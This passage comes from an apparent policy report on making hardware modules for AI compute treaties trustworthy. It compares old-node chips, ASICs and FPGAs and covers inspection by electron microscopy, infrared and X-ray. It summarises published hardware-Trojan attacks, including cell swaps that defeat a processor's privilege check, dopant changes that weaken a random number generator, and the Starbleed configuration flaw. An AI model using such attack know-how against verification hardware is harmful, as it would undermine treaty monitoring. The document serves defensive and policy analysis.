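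The ranking of the three older nodes depends on what one counts. The 65 nm chip had no identical pairs, but it had more near-identical ones than the 90 nm or 40 nm chip, with a top similarity score of 0.97. When Dorschel and colleagues simulated swaps between its ten most similar pairs, their software missed about half of the swaps for two of the pairs. The identical pair at 40 nm consists of one cell that supplies a constant 1 and another that supplies a constant 0, and the chip contained only 31 of these cells.

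An older process does not always make a chip easier to check. The 90 nm chip had one identical pair, XOR and XNOR, which made up 1.8 per cent of its cells, compared with 0.7 per cent for all five identical pairs on the 28 nm chip. In absolute terms, an attacker would have had almost as many places to make an invisible swap at 90 nm as at 28 nm, though only one kind of swap. The numbers depend on what the chip does, but hashing uses XOR gates heavily, so a tap that commits to traffic would contain many of them.

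Using better software, Dorschel and colleagues repeated the original search for replaced cells and found all 24, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. False alarms fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright specks in the photographs for vias. The older method works better on such images, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods.

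### Defeating a processor with two or three cells

Dorschel and colleagues showed what an attacker could do with look-alike gates by laying out Ibex, the small open-source processor used in the Parfait proof, at 65 nm and 28 nm. Ibex has a privilege check, a group of gates that decides whether a program may access protected memory or settings. Swapping three XNOR gates for XOR gates at 65 nm, or two inverters for buffers at 28 nm, made the check approve everything. Any program could then read secret keys that only the most trusted software should see, even if the original design had been proven secure.

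Dorschel and colleagues altered the chips only in layout and did not manufacture them. The attack is also crude because any program that tried something forbidden would succeed, which a routine test could reveal. A Trojan that activated only on a secret trigger would need many more swaps.

The 65 nm version is easier to detect than the 28 nm version because no two 65 nm cells are identical. If inspectors had an even chance of missing each swap, they would miss all three in one chip out of eight, and photographing a second and third chip would soon show whether cells had been swapped. Photographing more chips does not help when the patterns are identical, because the wrong cell would look right every time.

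A fixed-function module has no privilege levels to attack, but a few of its gates control whether it logs a packet or approves a job, and those gates are as small a target as privilege-level circuitry would be.

### Banning the look-alikes

Designers can avoid this problem by instructing their software not to use any cell that has a lookalike with a different function. For the 28 nm chip, Dorschel and colleagues banned nine types of cell in eight variants each. The ban made the circuit only 0.013 per cent larger, worsened its timing by 0.047 per cent and raised its power use by 0.022 per cent.

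A corrupt factory could still use the banned cells, since they remain in its library. But no cell in the approved design would look like them, so a banned cell would stand out anywhere on the chip. Designers need to analyse each library only once, using either photographs or the factory's data on via locations.

Two states could each analyse the cell library for themselves, then write a list of permitted cells into their agreed specification. For a small module, engineers could restrict the design further, to perhaps a dozen types of cell that look as different as possible. The circuit would be larger, but it could still perform any logic function, since NAND gates alone are enough for that. The choice of node would then matter less. A 28 nm chip without look-alike cells might well be easier to check than a 90 nm chip full of XOR and XNOR gates.

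### Changes to wiring and doping

Dorschel and colleagues consider only an adversary who swaps one standard cell for another from the same library. That covers a hacker who alters the design files sent to the factory, or a single corrupt employee. They doubt that any practical defence exists against a factory with unlimited freedom to alter the chip, and a factory controlled by a rival state would have nearly that much freedom.

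Such a factory could leave every cell in place and alter the wiring. The hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang gives an example in his 2024 talk *IRIS*. The AES-256 cipher scrambles data in 14 rounds, and a chip can save space by sending the data through the same circuit 14 times. A small edit to the middle layers of wiring could change the chip so that only two of those rounds take effect. The encryption would be weak, but the chip would take just as long, draw about the same power, and still decrypt whatever it had encrypted.

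Photographs of the cells from the back would not show this edit, so inspectors also have to strip and photograph the wiring. This is easier with older processes, where a simple chip may need only five or six layers of metal. A tap that only hashes traffic is also less vulnerable to this edit than one that encrypts, because the host recomputes every hash and a shortened hash function would produce a mismatch on the first day.

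Altered doping is harder to see. Doping means adding traces of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues made an inverter always output 1 by replacing one kind of dopant with another in a few of its transistors. The metal, transistor gates and outlines of the active silicon stayed the same.

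They then applied the idea to the published design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts a random 128-bit number with a random 128-bit key to produce its output. The doping change fixed the whole key and all but 32 bits of the number. The output still passed the standard American tests of randomness, but an attacker who knew the fixed bits would need to try only 2^32 possibilities, about four billion, which a computer can do in minutes.

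Either side could exploit this change in a treaty module. A host that had planted it could work out the tap's signing key and forge its records. A verifier could guess the random numbers that hide the traffic behind the commitments, if the tap generated them itself. In a second example, Becker and colleagues altered two gates in a cipher circuit that was designed not to leak its secret key through its power consumption. They changed only how much power the gates used, not the circuit's logic, but the key could then be recovered by measuring the circuit's power consumption.

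In 2014, Sugawara and colleagues replied with *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*. Dorschel and colleagues note that its methods make doping differences visible in an electron microscope, but they expect good images of this kind across an entire die to be costly and difficult to get. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) puts the cost of imaging the contact layer, where such differences can show, at 16 times that of a metal layer, and calls detection extremely difficult for large designs on new nodes.

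A sixteenfold cost might be bearable for a small module made on an old node. Inspectors could also confine this kind of imaging to the random number generator and the circuits that handle keys. A tap that gets its random numbers from the host needs no generator, unless it has to create its own signing key.

Electrical measurements could also help, because an added circuit slightly changes a chip's power use. However, *Two Countermeasures* warns that they typically miss Trojans more than a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the design. A small gate count therefore helps at any process node. The detection limit is between 100,000 and 1 million gates on a chip with a billion gates, but between 5 and 50 on a module with 50,000.

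### A different die in the package

An attacker that can put another chip in the same package doesn't need to alter the approved one. Manufacturers' labels are poor evidence of what is inside. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) recalls dissolving the cases of memory cards that were all sold as the same 2-gigabyte Kingston product. They contained a wide variety of chips, some of them probably from unauthorised production runs.

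An older manufacturing process makes a chip easier to inspect, but it also makes a substitute cheaper to produce. In a talk, bunnie Huang estimates that an attacker could produce a doctored network chip on a process of about 65 nm for less than $300,000 in upfront costs, which a state could easily afford.

A courier or a warehouse worker could also make the swap after inspectors have taken their sample. To catch a substitute, inspectors need a way to look inside each module without damaging it.

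### Seeing through silicon with infrared light

Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of roughly 1,000 to 1,100 nm, which ordinary camera sensors can barely detect. Huang shines this light through the back of a chip, which can already be mounted on its circuit board, and photographs the reflection from the lowest metal layers. He has built a manual imaging setup for less than €300 and an automated one for about €5,000.

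The resolution is about one micrometre, and a typical logic gate at 28 nm is 0.8 micrometres tall. At 130 nm, gates are roughly three times as tall and appear as fuzzy blobs that vary with the type of gate. An inspector could count them but could not be sure what each one does. Huang thinks a careless addition of 10 to 100 gates would probably show up, because it would disturb the arrangement of the surrounding cells.

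Memory is easier to spot. In 2026, bunnie studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* examined images of the Baochip-1x, a 22 nm chip, taken with an expensive laser instrument. Individual memory cells were too small to see, but Huang could count the columns and match each block of memory to the published design. He thinks even a far cheaper home-built setup would reveal an extra block, which would prevent a spy from hiding several kilobytes of memory in the chip.

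A single extra row of memory is harder to detect. If the attacker could customise the memory at the factory, Huang would definitely expect to detect the row on an older node, but only probably at 22 nm. He concludes that infrared inspection leaves room for at most a few dozen hidden bytes, which is much too little for stolen model weights but enough for a 32-byte secret key.

Huang also proposes combining the camera with a self-test, in which the chip mixes its internal state into a checksum. A Trojan would need extra memory and gates to fake the correct checksum, and if the test included enough state, those gates would be visible in infrared. By his rough calculation, a 28 nm chip would need only a few bits of state, and chips made on newer nodes would need more.

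Infrared inspection works only if the package leaves the back of the silicon bare. The silicon must also be lightly doped, because heavily doped wafers scatter the light. Huang lists Intel as a maker that uses such wafers and puts a question mark beside SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Two states using this method would have to specify both the package and the wafer when ordering chips.

### Seeing more with X-rays

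X-ray ptychography gives much sharper pictures. An instrument scans a narrow X-ray beam across the chip and records how the X-rays scatter, and a computer uses this data to reconstruct a three-dimensional image. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024) reports a resolution of 4 nm on a commercial 7 nm chip. That resolution is fine enough to trace the wiring of any chip made with an older process.

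But it is slow, and *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips et al., 2025) says that such methods lack the speed for large-scale inspection. The 2024 experiment captured 14,000 resolution elements (3D pixels) per second. If a module's logic covers a quarter of a square millimetre and its cells and wiring are five micrometres thick, imaging it at 4 nm would take more than 40 years at that rate. At 40 nm, which should be enough for the vias of a 90 nm chip, it would take about 16 days. This is probably the clearest advantage of an old node, since making the details ten times larger cuts the number of pixels by a factor of a thousand.

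The other obstacle is access to a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, which the method needs. *BeST* (2026) describes imaging part of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller at the PETRA III synchrotron in Hamburg, which required thinning the chip from the back first. Both the United States and China have synchrotrons, so each could examine a few modules at home, but neither could examine thousands.

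Laboratory X-ray machines are not yet a substitute. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) concludes that the semiconductor industry has no great option for fast, non-destructive imaging below 500 nm on its own premises. The paper tests a faster detector for a laboratory X-ray machine. With the previous detector, scanning one region of a chip took about 240 hours.

### How many chips to take apart

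The number of chips that inspectors have to destroy depends on how the attacker made the change. A change to the masks appears in every chip, so one good teardown can find it, even in a batch of a million. Ansari regards a back door across a whole production run as the more serious threat from states.

Small chips complicate this a little. One mask has room for about 200 copies of a chip that is two millimetres square, and an attacker might alter just one of them. Inspectors could check every copy with about 200 teardowns if they took one chip from each position on the mask before the factory cut up the wafer. If they picked chips at random from a finished batch, they would need 598 teardowns for a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one.

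Swapped chips may make up a much smaller share of a batch. If a fraction *p* of the chips is bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all good is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95 per cent confidence, inspectors need that chance to be below 5 per cent. This takes 299 samples if 1 per cent of the chips are bad, as in the earlier example of 10,000 modules, and 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are bad. In general, inspectors need roughly 3/*p* samples.

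If inspectors recognise only half of the bad chips they open, they need 598 samples instead of 299. Photographing the cells of 299 small modules at 90 nm, at four hours each, would take one microscope 50 days of continuous use, not counting sample preparation. For 2,995 modules it would take about 500 days, and the inspectors would destroy almost 3,000 working devices.

Infrared imaging is a much better way to look for substitutes, because inspectors can scan every module. Huang's automated microscope takes less than ten seconds per image and needs about 200 images per chip, so scanning a chip takes roughly half an hour. Twenty of these machines could scan 10,000 modules in 12 days. Inspectors would easily spot a substitute die with a different arrangement of memory and logic, but they could miss one that copied the approved layout and changed only a few gates.

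*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reviews the defences against attacks from design through to manufacture and also concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It recommends layering several techniques, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips, and suggests that neutral bodies carry out the checks.

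For a treaty module, these inspection methods could complement each other fairly well. Inspectors would scan every unit in infrared, photograph the cells of a few hundred, strip the wiring of a handful, and look for altered doping only around the keys. They would be most likely to miss a subtle change in very few units. An attacker would need a second set of masks or a separate production run to make those units, and then a way to slip them into the supply. The main defence against such a swap is guards and seals between the factory and the data centre, which don't depend on the process node.

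### Who could manufacture the chip

Rivals have plenty of factories to choose from at 28 nm and above, including those of TSMC and UMC in Taiwan, GlobalFoundries and SkyWater in the United States, and SMIC and Hua Hong in China. China can also make much more advanced chips. The Next Web's *Huawei's 'chip queen' returns from seven years in the shadows* reports that SMIC made a 7 nm processor for a Huawei phone in 2023 without the most advanced lithography machines. The analysis firm TechInsights confirmed this without Huawei's help by taking the chip apart.

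Another advantage of the oldest nodes is that some have public descriptions of their standard cells. Factories usually keep these descriptions confidential, and designers who sign a factory's non-disclosure agreement cannot publish a layout that contains the cells. According to Flashbots, the most advanced process with an open description is SkyWater's at 130 nm. With a closed process, the two governments would have to persuade the factory to show its cells to inspectors from both sides. That is probably easier for a 28 nm process than for a new one, because the older process's secrets have lost much of their value.

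Flashbots estimates that a chip made at 130 nm can cost 20 times as much as the same chip at 28 nm and be five to ten times worse in speed or power use. Larger features are also easier for an attacker to probe. These drawbacks might be acceptable for a module that can run slowly, because 130 nm offers an open library and visible gates. For a faster module, 40 nm with a restricted set of cells looks like a reasonable compromise. Puschner and colleagues found every change on their 40 nm chip, and only 31 of its cells were identical to another cell.

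A factory's location may matter more than its process node. If the factory is in one of the rival states, the other has to assume that the host government can order changes to the masks, the doping and the packaging. A factory in a third country would be less likely to receive such orders, but it would still need strict control of its files because, as Dorschel and colleagues point out, one person with access to them could swap a cell.

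## Is an FPGA easier to trust than a purpose-made chip?

An FPGA protects better than an ASIC against a corrupt factory that aims a Trojan at a particular gate. Dorschel and colleagues needed to swap only two or three cells to defeat a processor, but they had to know which ones. An FPGA leaves the factory blank, so nobody there can tell which of its thousands of identical blocks will later control whether a packet gets logged. But both states have to trust a loading circuit that neither designed, and researchers have found serious flaws in such circuits.

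### Blocks, wires and a configuration file

Most of an FPGA is a grid of logic blocks. Each block contains a lookup table, a tiny memory with one entry for every combination of its inputs. A table with four inputs has 16 entries, and a designer can fill them in to make the block compute any function of those inputs. Most blocks also have a memory cell that holds the result until the next clock tick. Wires run between the blocks, with switches where they meet, and a separate memory cell sets each switch.

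The configuration file, or bitstream, sets the value of each of these cells. AMD's Spartan-7 XC7S50, a fairly small FPGA, has 32,600 lookup tables and needs a file of about 17.5 million bits. When the power comes on, the loading circuit reads the file from a separate memory chip, decrypts it if necessary, checks it and writes it into the grid. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, but flash and antifuse FPGAs keep it. Antifuse FPGAs form permanent connections, so their owner can configure them only once.

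Manufacturers also add fixed circuits around the grid, such as memory blocks, clock generators, fast transceivers and, in many newer chips, whole processors. No configuration file can change these circuits or the loading circuit, so inspectors have to treat them like any other purpose-made hardware.

### Hiding the target from the factory

Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of a module's logic on an FPGA. Both sides could audit the configuration, and the FPGA's uniform grid might be easier to check for physical changes. Designers could also vary the configuration without changing what it does, which would make many Trojans impractical. Petrie and Aarne cite *Hardware Trojan Attacks in FPGA Devices* (Mal-Sarkar, Krishna and colleagues, 2014) for this last idea.

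The basic argument goes back at least to Trimberger (2007). *Trusted Design in FPGAs* compared an FPGA to a computer whose program is not present while the factory builds the machine. Trimberger worked for Xilinx, a leading FPGA maker that AMD now owns, so he had an interest in the conclusion. He also argued that an attacker who doesn't know which chips will go into sensitive equipment has to alter all of them, and any of thousands of ordinary customers might then notice. Two states could use this in a treaty by buying chips from ordinary distributors without saying what they are for.

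The toy module that approves five jobs shows how varying the configuration works. Ignoring the reset wire, its approval signal depends on the request wire and the three bits of the count, so it fits in one four-input lookup table. Of the table's 16 entries, the five for counts of 0 to 4 with the request wire on are 1, and the other 11 are 0.

On an ASIC, a corrupt factory would know where the approval gates are and could add a Trojan that forces their output to 1. On an FPGA with 5,000 blocks, the states could choose a block for the table at random after the factory has delivered the chip. A Trojan in one block would then have a 1 in 5,000 chance of affecting the table. Sabotaging 50 blocks would raise the chance to 1 per cent.

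The factory could instead put a Trojan in every block, triggered by the table's contents. Designers can change the contents too, by connecting the four inputs in a different order or by having neighbouring blocks send or expect a signal in inverted form. For this function there are 12 orders that produce different tables, 16 ways to invert the inputs and two forms of the output. That makes 384 tables that do the same job, and a Trojan built to detect one of them would miss the other 383.

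Designers could also place two copies of the table in different blocks and have the device refuse a job whenever the copies disagree. If 50 of the 5,000 blocks contain Trojans, the chance that both copies land on sabotaged blocks is about 1 in 10,000. But the comparator that checks the copies has a 1 per cent chance of landing on a sabotaged block, which is about a hundred times higher.

Mal-Sarkar, Karam and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Validation for FPGA Trust under Hardware Trojan Attacks*, recommend testing the comparator exhaustively, which its small size makes feasible. This would expose a comparator that gives wrong answers, but not one with a Trojan that stays dormant until it receives a signal from elsewhere on the chip.

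Mal-Sarkar and colleagues' scheme runs two differently built copies of a circuit and turns on a third only when the first two disagree. For a small processor, it increased the number of logic elements from 2,082 to 7,244. It used 1.7 times as much power as a single copy, compared with 3.1 times for running three copies all the time. The researchers did not plant Trojans in real chips to see how many the scheme would stop.

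Neither state should be able to steer the random placement. Each could choose a secret number and publish its hash, then reveal the number only after both hashes are public. The sum of the two numbers would determine the placement software's random choices. Each state would run the software itself, and the two would compare the resulting files.

### Attacks that don't depend on the design

Mal-Sarkar and colleagues object that a factory can do a lot of damage without knowing the design. A Trojan in the clock generator could count to a large number and then speed up the clock until the logic fails. A Trojan beside the key memory could copy the key and leak it through the chip's power consumption. The regular grid even helps the attacker, because the clock generator and other special circuits are easy to spot in it.

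Trimberger accepted that the security circuits are a tempting target, but argued that they are much easier to verify than the whole chip because they are a small part of it. That would be a good answer if manufacturers showed inspectors the design of those circuits, but they generally keep it secret.

The loading circuit is a particular problem for random placement because it can reach every block. Some FPGAs also have an internal port through which a running design can read and rewrite its own configuration. A Trojan with the same reach would not need to contain the location of the approval logic, since somebody could send the location later. In a network tap, the host could send it in a single packet, because the host controls the traffic that passes through the chip and knows the placement from helping to audit the file.

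Random placement therefore stops only Trojans that nobody can direct after installation. Inspectors who rely on it should still closely examine the loading circuit and every input that the host controls.

Designers can partly protect the inputs. *TPAD* (2015) describes a test FPGA, made at 65 nm, that adds three randomised check bits to each of its four input and output blocks and three more to part of the memory. The chip grew by 15 per cent and used 0.07 per cent more power. An attacker who changes a signal blindly has one chance in eight of matching the three check bits, and ten independent changes would all go undetected about once in a billion attempts. The check bits detect altered data but not copied data, so they help the verifier, which wants an accurate log, more than they help a host that fears spying.

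### More silicon to inspect

An FPGA needs far more silicon than an ASIC for the same job. In 2007 Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose compared the two at 90 nm and found that, on average, logic on the FPGA took up 35 times the area, ran three to four times slower and used about 14 times as much power for switching.

An FPGA takes much longer to photograph than a purpose-made chip (ASIC), which cancels much of the benefit of a small design. At the imaging rates in the experiment by Puschner and colleagues, photographing an FPGA big enough to hold a module of 50,000 cells would take five and a half days at 90 nm, compared with about four hours for an ASIC. At 28 nm, it would take 43 hours, compared with a little over one hour. But inspectors would not have to repeat the work whenever the agreement changed, because an approved FPGA could run new designs.

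An FPGA's uniform grid makes some changes easier to find. Software can compare each block with its neighbours and flag any that differ, even without the manufacturer's layout. But this comparison will miss an alteration if the factory has made the same one to every block. To find it, inspectors would need an approved layout to check the chip against. Two states would already have that layout for an ASIC they had commissioned, but for an FPGA they would have to get it from the manufacturer.

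An FPGA's spare capacity is another drawback. Huang's infrared method relies on a spy having almost nowhere to hide data. The XC7S50 has about 340 kilobytes of block memory, and a simple tap might leave most of it empty. A Trojan could store stolen keys there without adding any memory of its own. Designers could fill the unused space with random data and check it regularly, which takes little effort but gives both sides one more thing to agree on.

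The states could avoid several of these problems by designing an FPGA themselves. Open-source tools such as FABulous generate the grid, and engineers have used them to make small FPGAs on SkyWater's 130 nm process. The layout would be public, and the loading circuit could be very simple. But the chip would be slow, both because it is an FPGA and because the process is old, and the states would lose the protection of buying an ordinary product that thousands of other customers use.

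### Can both sides audit the configuration?

Even a published configuration file can be unreadable, because most manufacturers keep the format secret. Their design software can also run to tens of gigabytes. In *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance*, Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders (2021) tried to prove that finished files matched the designs they came from. They used small FPGAs from the American company Lattice because an open-source project had worked out the format and could turn a file back into a list of gates.

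With the manufacturer's ordinary software, only 12 per cent of the test designs passed. The others failed because the software had rearranged them so much that the checker could no longer match the two versions, which did not necessarily mean they were faulty. In an early trial, even a counter that blinked a light failed because the software had removed an unneeded memory cell.

Cahill and colleagues then used an open-source program to translate each design into gates before the manufacturer's software processed it, and switched to a checker made for FPGAs. All the designs passed. When the researchers made small malicious changes, such as crossing two wires or sending an internal signal to an extra output, the checker found every change that affected what the circuit did.

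| | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the largest designs | 3,000 to 4,000 lookup tables |
| Time to confirm an unaltered design | 3 seconds to 5 minutes |
| Average time to reject an altered design | 8 seconds to 5 hours, depending on the design |
| Slowest cases | no answer after more than a week |
| Extra lookup tables needed | 15 to 17 per cent |

One of the designs was an AES encryption circuit with about 3,200 lookup tables, so the method can already handle the kind of cryptography a module would need. The states should agree beforehand to count a check that runs on for days as a failure. They would also have to verify the first translation from code to gates, and could use the two sets of independent tools described earlier to do so.

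Besides the chips in this experiment, open tools now support larger Lattice parts, much of AMD's 28 nm range and several FPGAs from the Chinese company Gowin, though not all equally well. Engineers still depend on the manufacturers' software for the newest and largest FPGAs.

Commercial checkers cover more chips. Siemens sells a checking process that follows a design through to the configuration file, and presents it as a way to meet the US defence department's assurance levels for FPGAs (Siemens, 2025). According to Siemens, the process uses one of its own programs and one from the American company Graf Research. China would have little reason to accept results from closed software that the Pentagon's suppliers use, but the United States could run it as an extra check.

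Inspectors also need to know that the chip is running the approved file. Trimberger considered it a major advantage that they can read the configuration back from a working FPGA without destroying the chip. But the data passes through the chip's own circuits, so a manufacturer could build in a Trojan that returns the approved file while the grid runs a different one. Readback is therefore a good way to catch a host that has loaded the wrong file, but it does little to expose a corrupt manufacturer.

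### Two flaws in the silicon

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs reported an undocumented way into the ProASIC3, a flash FPGA sold for military use. They extracted a secret key by analysing the chip's physical emissions. Anyone with that key could read the chip's configuration, reprogram it or disable it, even if the owner had locked it.

Early press reports blamed China. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, denies ever making that claim and writes that the manufacturer, Microsemi, confirmed that the access was through its own factory test interface. Microsemi denied that there was a risk and pointed out, in a statement discussed by Schneier (2012) in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, that customers could disable the interface by choosing the highest security setting.

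Whoever is right about the risk, this case is a problem for the FPGA proposal. The interface was part of the design, so a chip that matched the manufacturer's layout would still contain it, and random placement would not have affected it. Wide commercial use did not expose it quickly either. eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries* reports that the chip went on sale in 2005 and that designers used it in the Boeing 787. Nobody outside the company described the interface in public until seven years after the chip went on sale.

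Microsemi licensed technology to protect its next generation of FPGAs against this kind of analysis. Skorobogatov explains that removing the interface requires a new chip design, so owners of existing chips could only make an attack slower and more expensive.

The second flaw, Starbleed, affected many more chips. In *The Unpatchable Silicon*, Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020) broke the protection of configuration files on Xilinx's 7-series FPGAs by making the chip's own loading circuit reveal the decrypted file. The older Virtex-6 had the same flaw. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020) adds that an attacker could also alter the file to insert a Trojan, in some cases without physical access to the chip.

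A treaty module's configuration could be public, so losing its secrecy would matter less than it does to a company. The ability to alter the file would matter a great deal, because the host has the chip in its building for years and could load a version that omits part of the traffic. The researchers thought Xilinx's newest chips were very unlikely to have the flaw, but owners of affected chips can remove it only by replacing them. Those chips include AMD's 28 nm range, the best documented family of larger FPGAs, which would otherwise be an obvious choice for a module.

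Trimberger describes an old precaution that avoids relying on the loading circuit's cryptography: load the FPGA once in a secure place, then keep the power on permanently. Inspectors from both states could watch the loading, seal the configuration pins and connect a battery. A loss of power would erase the configuration, and the inspectors would have to return to reload it, which could be a nuisance with 10,000 modules. Antifuse FPGAs need no battery and would still let the states choose a random placement after manufacture, but they could not be reloaded or repaired later.

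### Who makes FPGAs

American companies dominate the FPGA market. AMD sells FPGAs from 28 nm down to 7 nm, and its main rival is Altera. Lattice makes smaller chips at 40, 28 and 16 nm, and Microchip, which bought Microsemi in 2018, offers flash FPGAs at 28 nm and above.

China has several FPGA suppliers, including Pango, Anlogic, Gowin and Fudan Microelectronics. Most of their established products use processes between 55 and 22 nm, which are advanced enough for a simple module. Each state could therefore buy a suitable FPGA from a domestic company, but neither would be keen to rely on the other's. European FPGAs are a possible compromise. Cologne Chip in Germany sells a 28 nm FPGA made in Dresden, and NanoXplore in France makes FPGAs for spacecraft.

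*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes building network taps from FPGAs with very little logic and no software. But it treats any chip that the relying party did not make at home as untrusted, including one bought from a third country, even after inspection.

### Nuclear plants and a pocket computer

Nuclear engineers have used FPGAs in safety systems for years. In 2009 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved an FPGA-based system that closes steam and feedwater valves at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. The Ukrainian company Radiy has supplied FPGA-based safety systems to reactors in Ukraine and Bulgaria. The international standard IEC 62566 covers how such chips are developed for the most important safety functions, and Siemens lists it among the standards its checking tools support.

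Plant operators like FPGAs because the logic can run without an operating system, which leaves less to go wrong and less for a regulator to review. They can also move the design code to another chip when a manufacturer discontinues the old one, which matters in a plant that runs for 60 years. The American system can hold two versions of the same logic produced in different ways, much like the varied copies that Mal-Sarkar and colleagues propose.

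This is good evidence that regulators can review an FPGA design thoroughly, but they mainly look for mistakes and breakdowns, and generally assume that the chip's manufacturer is honest. Skorobogatov lists nuclear power plants among the places that use the ProASIC3, so approval for a safety system evidently did not require finding the test interface.

Andrew Huang designed Precursor, a pocket computer for private messages and passwords, with a hostile manufacturer in mind. He built it around an FPGA so that owners can compile the processor from source code instead of trusting a ready-made one. Its FPGA, the XC7S50, has the Starbleed flaw, so an owner who fears physical attack also has to protect the hardware, for instance by sealing it in epoxy.

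Precursor's owner is also its user and wants to keep everyone else out. A treaty module sits in the building of a host that may want to break into it, so a weak loading circuit is much more dangerous there. Huang has since worked on the Baochip-1x, a purpose-made chip, so his example supports both approaches.

### Repairing a module without letting anyone subvert it

If engineers find a fault in fixed logic after installation, the states must accept the fault or replace every module. Engineers can repair a reloadable FPGA in minutes, but anyone who gains control of the reloading process can replace the whole design.

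Under Petrie and Aarne's proposal, an update would need signatures from a set number of named parties. With two rivals, the natural rule is that both must sign, but then a state that benefits from a flaw can block its repair. Adding a neutral party and requiring two signatures out of three would prevent one rival from blocking a repair alone, but it would also let the other rival and the neutral party impose changes on it. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, so that adjusting a number within an agreed range would need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system.

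A host could deliberately reload an old version of the file that has a known flaw, because its signatures are still valid. The module therefore has to store the number of its latest version and reject anything older. Petrie and Aarne also discuss a minimal version that no later update could revoke. This would protect the host from excessive restrictions, but nobody could repair a flaw in that version without the host's cooperation.

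Cryptography is the part of a module most likely to need repair. A tap signs its records so that the verifier can tell they are genuine, and the signatures must stay secure for as long as the treaty lasts, which might be decades. Signature schemes based on lattices, a type of mathematical grid, are among the main candidates because designers expect them to withstand quantum computers. One of these schemes, ML-DSA, is a US standard.

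Such expectations can be wrong. Rainbow, a signature scheme based on different mathematics, was also meant to withstand quantum computers and reached the final round of the contest that produced ML-DSA. In 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens showed that an ordinary laptop could break one version in a weekend. ML-DSA has held up so far, and the US standards agency NIST advises organisations to move to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

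A module with ML-DSA hard-wired into it would probably be safe today, but nobody can promise that it will be safe in ten or twenty years. If somebody found a practical attack on ML-DSA, the host could forge records. Commitments the verifier had already stored would remain useful, since a later forgery cannot change the verifier's copy. But the states could no longer rely on the signature to show that new records came from the tap, and would have to replace every module.

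They could reduce this risk by choosing a signature scheme that relies only on a hash function. A tap that makes commitments already relies on a hash function, so the signature would add no new mathematical assumption. One such scheme, LMS, builds each signing key from a fixed supply of single-use keys. With 2^20 of them, a tap could sign a summary of its records every five minutes for almost ten years. The tap must never use the same single-use key twice, so it needs a counter that survives power cuts and that the host cannot turn back.

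An FPGA only partly avoids the problem, because its loading circuit also checks signatures, and that check is usually hard-wired. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2023) show that Xilinx's UltraScale+ chips use RSA, which a large quantum computer could break. An attacker with such a computer could forge an update and take over the module, whatever signature scheme the rest of the design used. TU Graz concludes from Starbleed that designers should keep the unpatchable part small and put everything else in reconfigurable logic. For a treaty module, that could mean a very small fixed loader that checks hash-based signatures, with the rest of the design reconfigurable.

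### Cost and waiting time

Most of the cost of an ASIC comes from developing it, and each additional copy costs little. Masks for a 28 nm chip cost on the order of a million dollars or more, and Flashbots puts commercial design software at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a year. Suppose an ASIC costs $2 million to develop and $5 a copy, while a suitable old FPGA costs $60. The ASIC becomes cheaper only after about 36,000 modules. For an agreement that needs 10,000, the FPGA would save more than a million dollars, though either option would cost very little compared with the data centres.

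The difference in time matters more. A simple ASIC might take six months to a year to design and check, then another three or four months to manufacture and package. Distributors can often ship FPGAs within weeks, although buyers sometimes waited a year during the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022. States in a hurry could start with FPGAs and replace them with ASICs once both sides approve a final design. The estimates below are rough and leave out the time needed to negotiate and inspect.

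| | Trailing-node ASIC | Old FPGA (28 nm and above) | New FPGA (16 nm and below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectability | Best: little logic, and the states can own the layout | Mixed: open tools can read some configuration files, but the silicon is larger and its layout secret | Worst: tiny features, fixed processors and mostly closed tools |
| Speed | Fast for its node | Three to four times slower than an ASIC on the same node | Fast, with transceivers suited to data-centre links |
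| Cost | Millions of dollars to develop, then a few dollars each | Usually tens to hundreds of dollars each | Up to thousands of dollars each or more |
| Lead time | About nine to sixteen months | Weeks if in stock | Weeks to months |
| Repair | Replace every module | Reload, unless the flaw is in the fixed circuits | Reload, unless the flaw is in the fixed circuits, of which there are more |

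## What happened when nuclear inspectors built electronics for both sides to trust?

No rival governments have ever used such a device under a treaty, although engineers started building them in the late 1980s to check nuclear warheads. Like an AI module, the devices raised fears that the host had rigged them and that they would give away the host's secrets.

Suppose a treaty obliges a state to dismantle warheads, and the state presents a sealed container. An inspector has to confirm that it holds a warhead without learning the warhead's design. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off gamma rays, and a detector can count how many arrive at each energy. The resulting spectrum depends on the material's isotopes, mass and shape, so an inspector who saw it could work out part of the design. An information barrier takes this measurement, analyses it and shows the inspector only a yes or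 a no, for instance as a green or red light.

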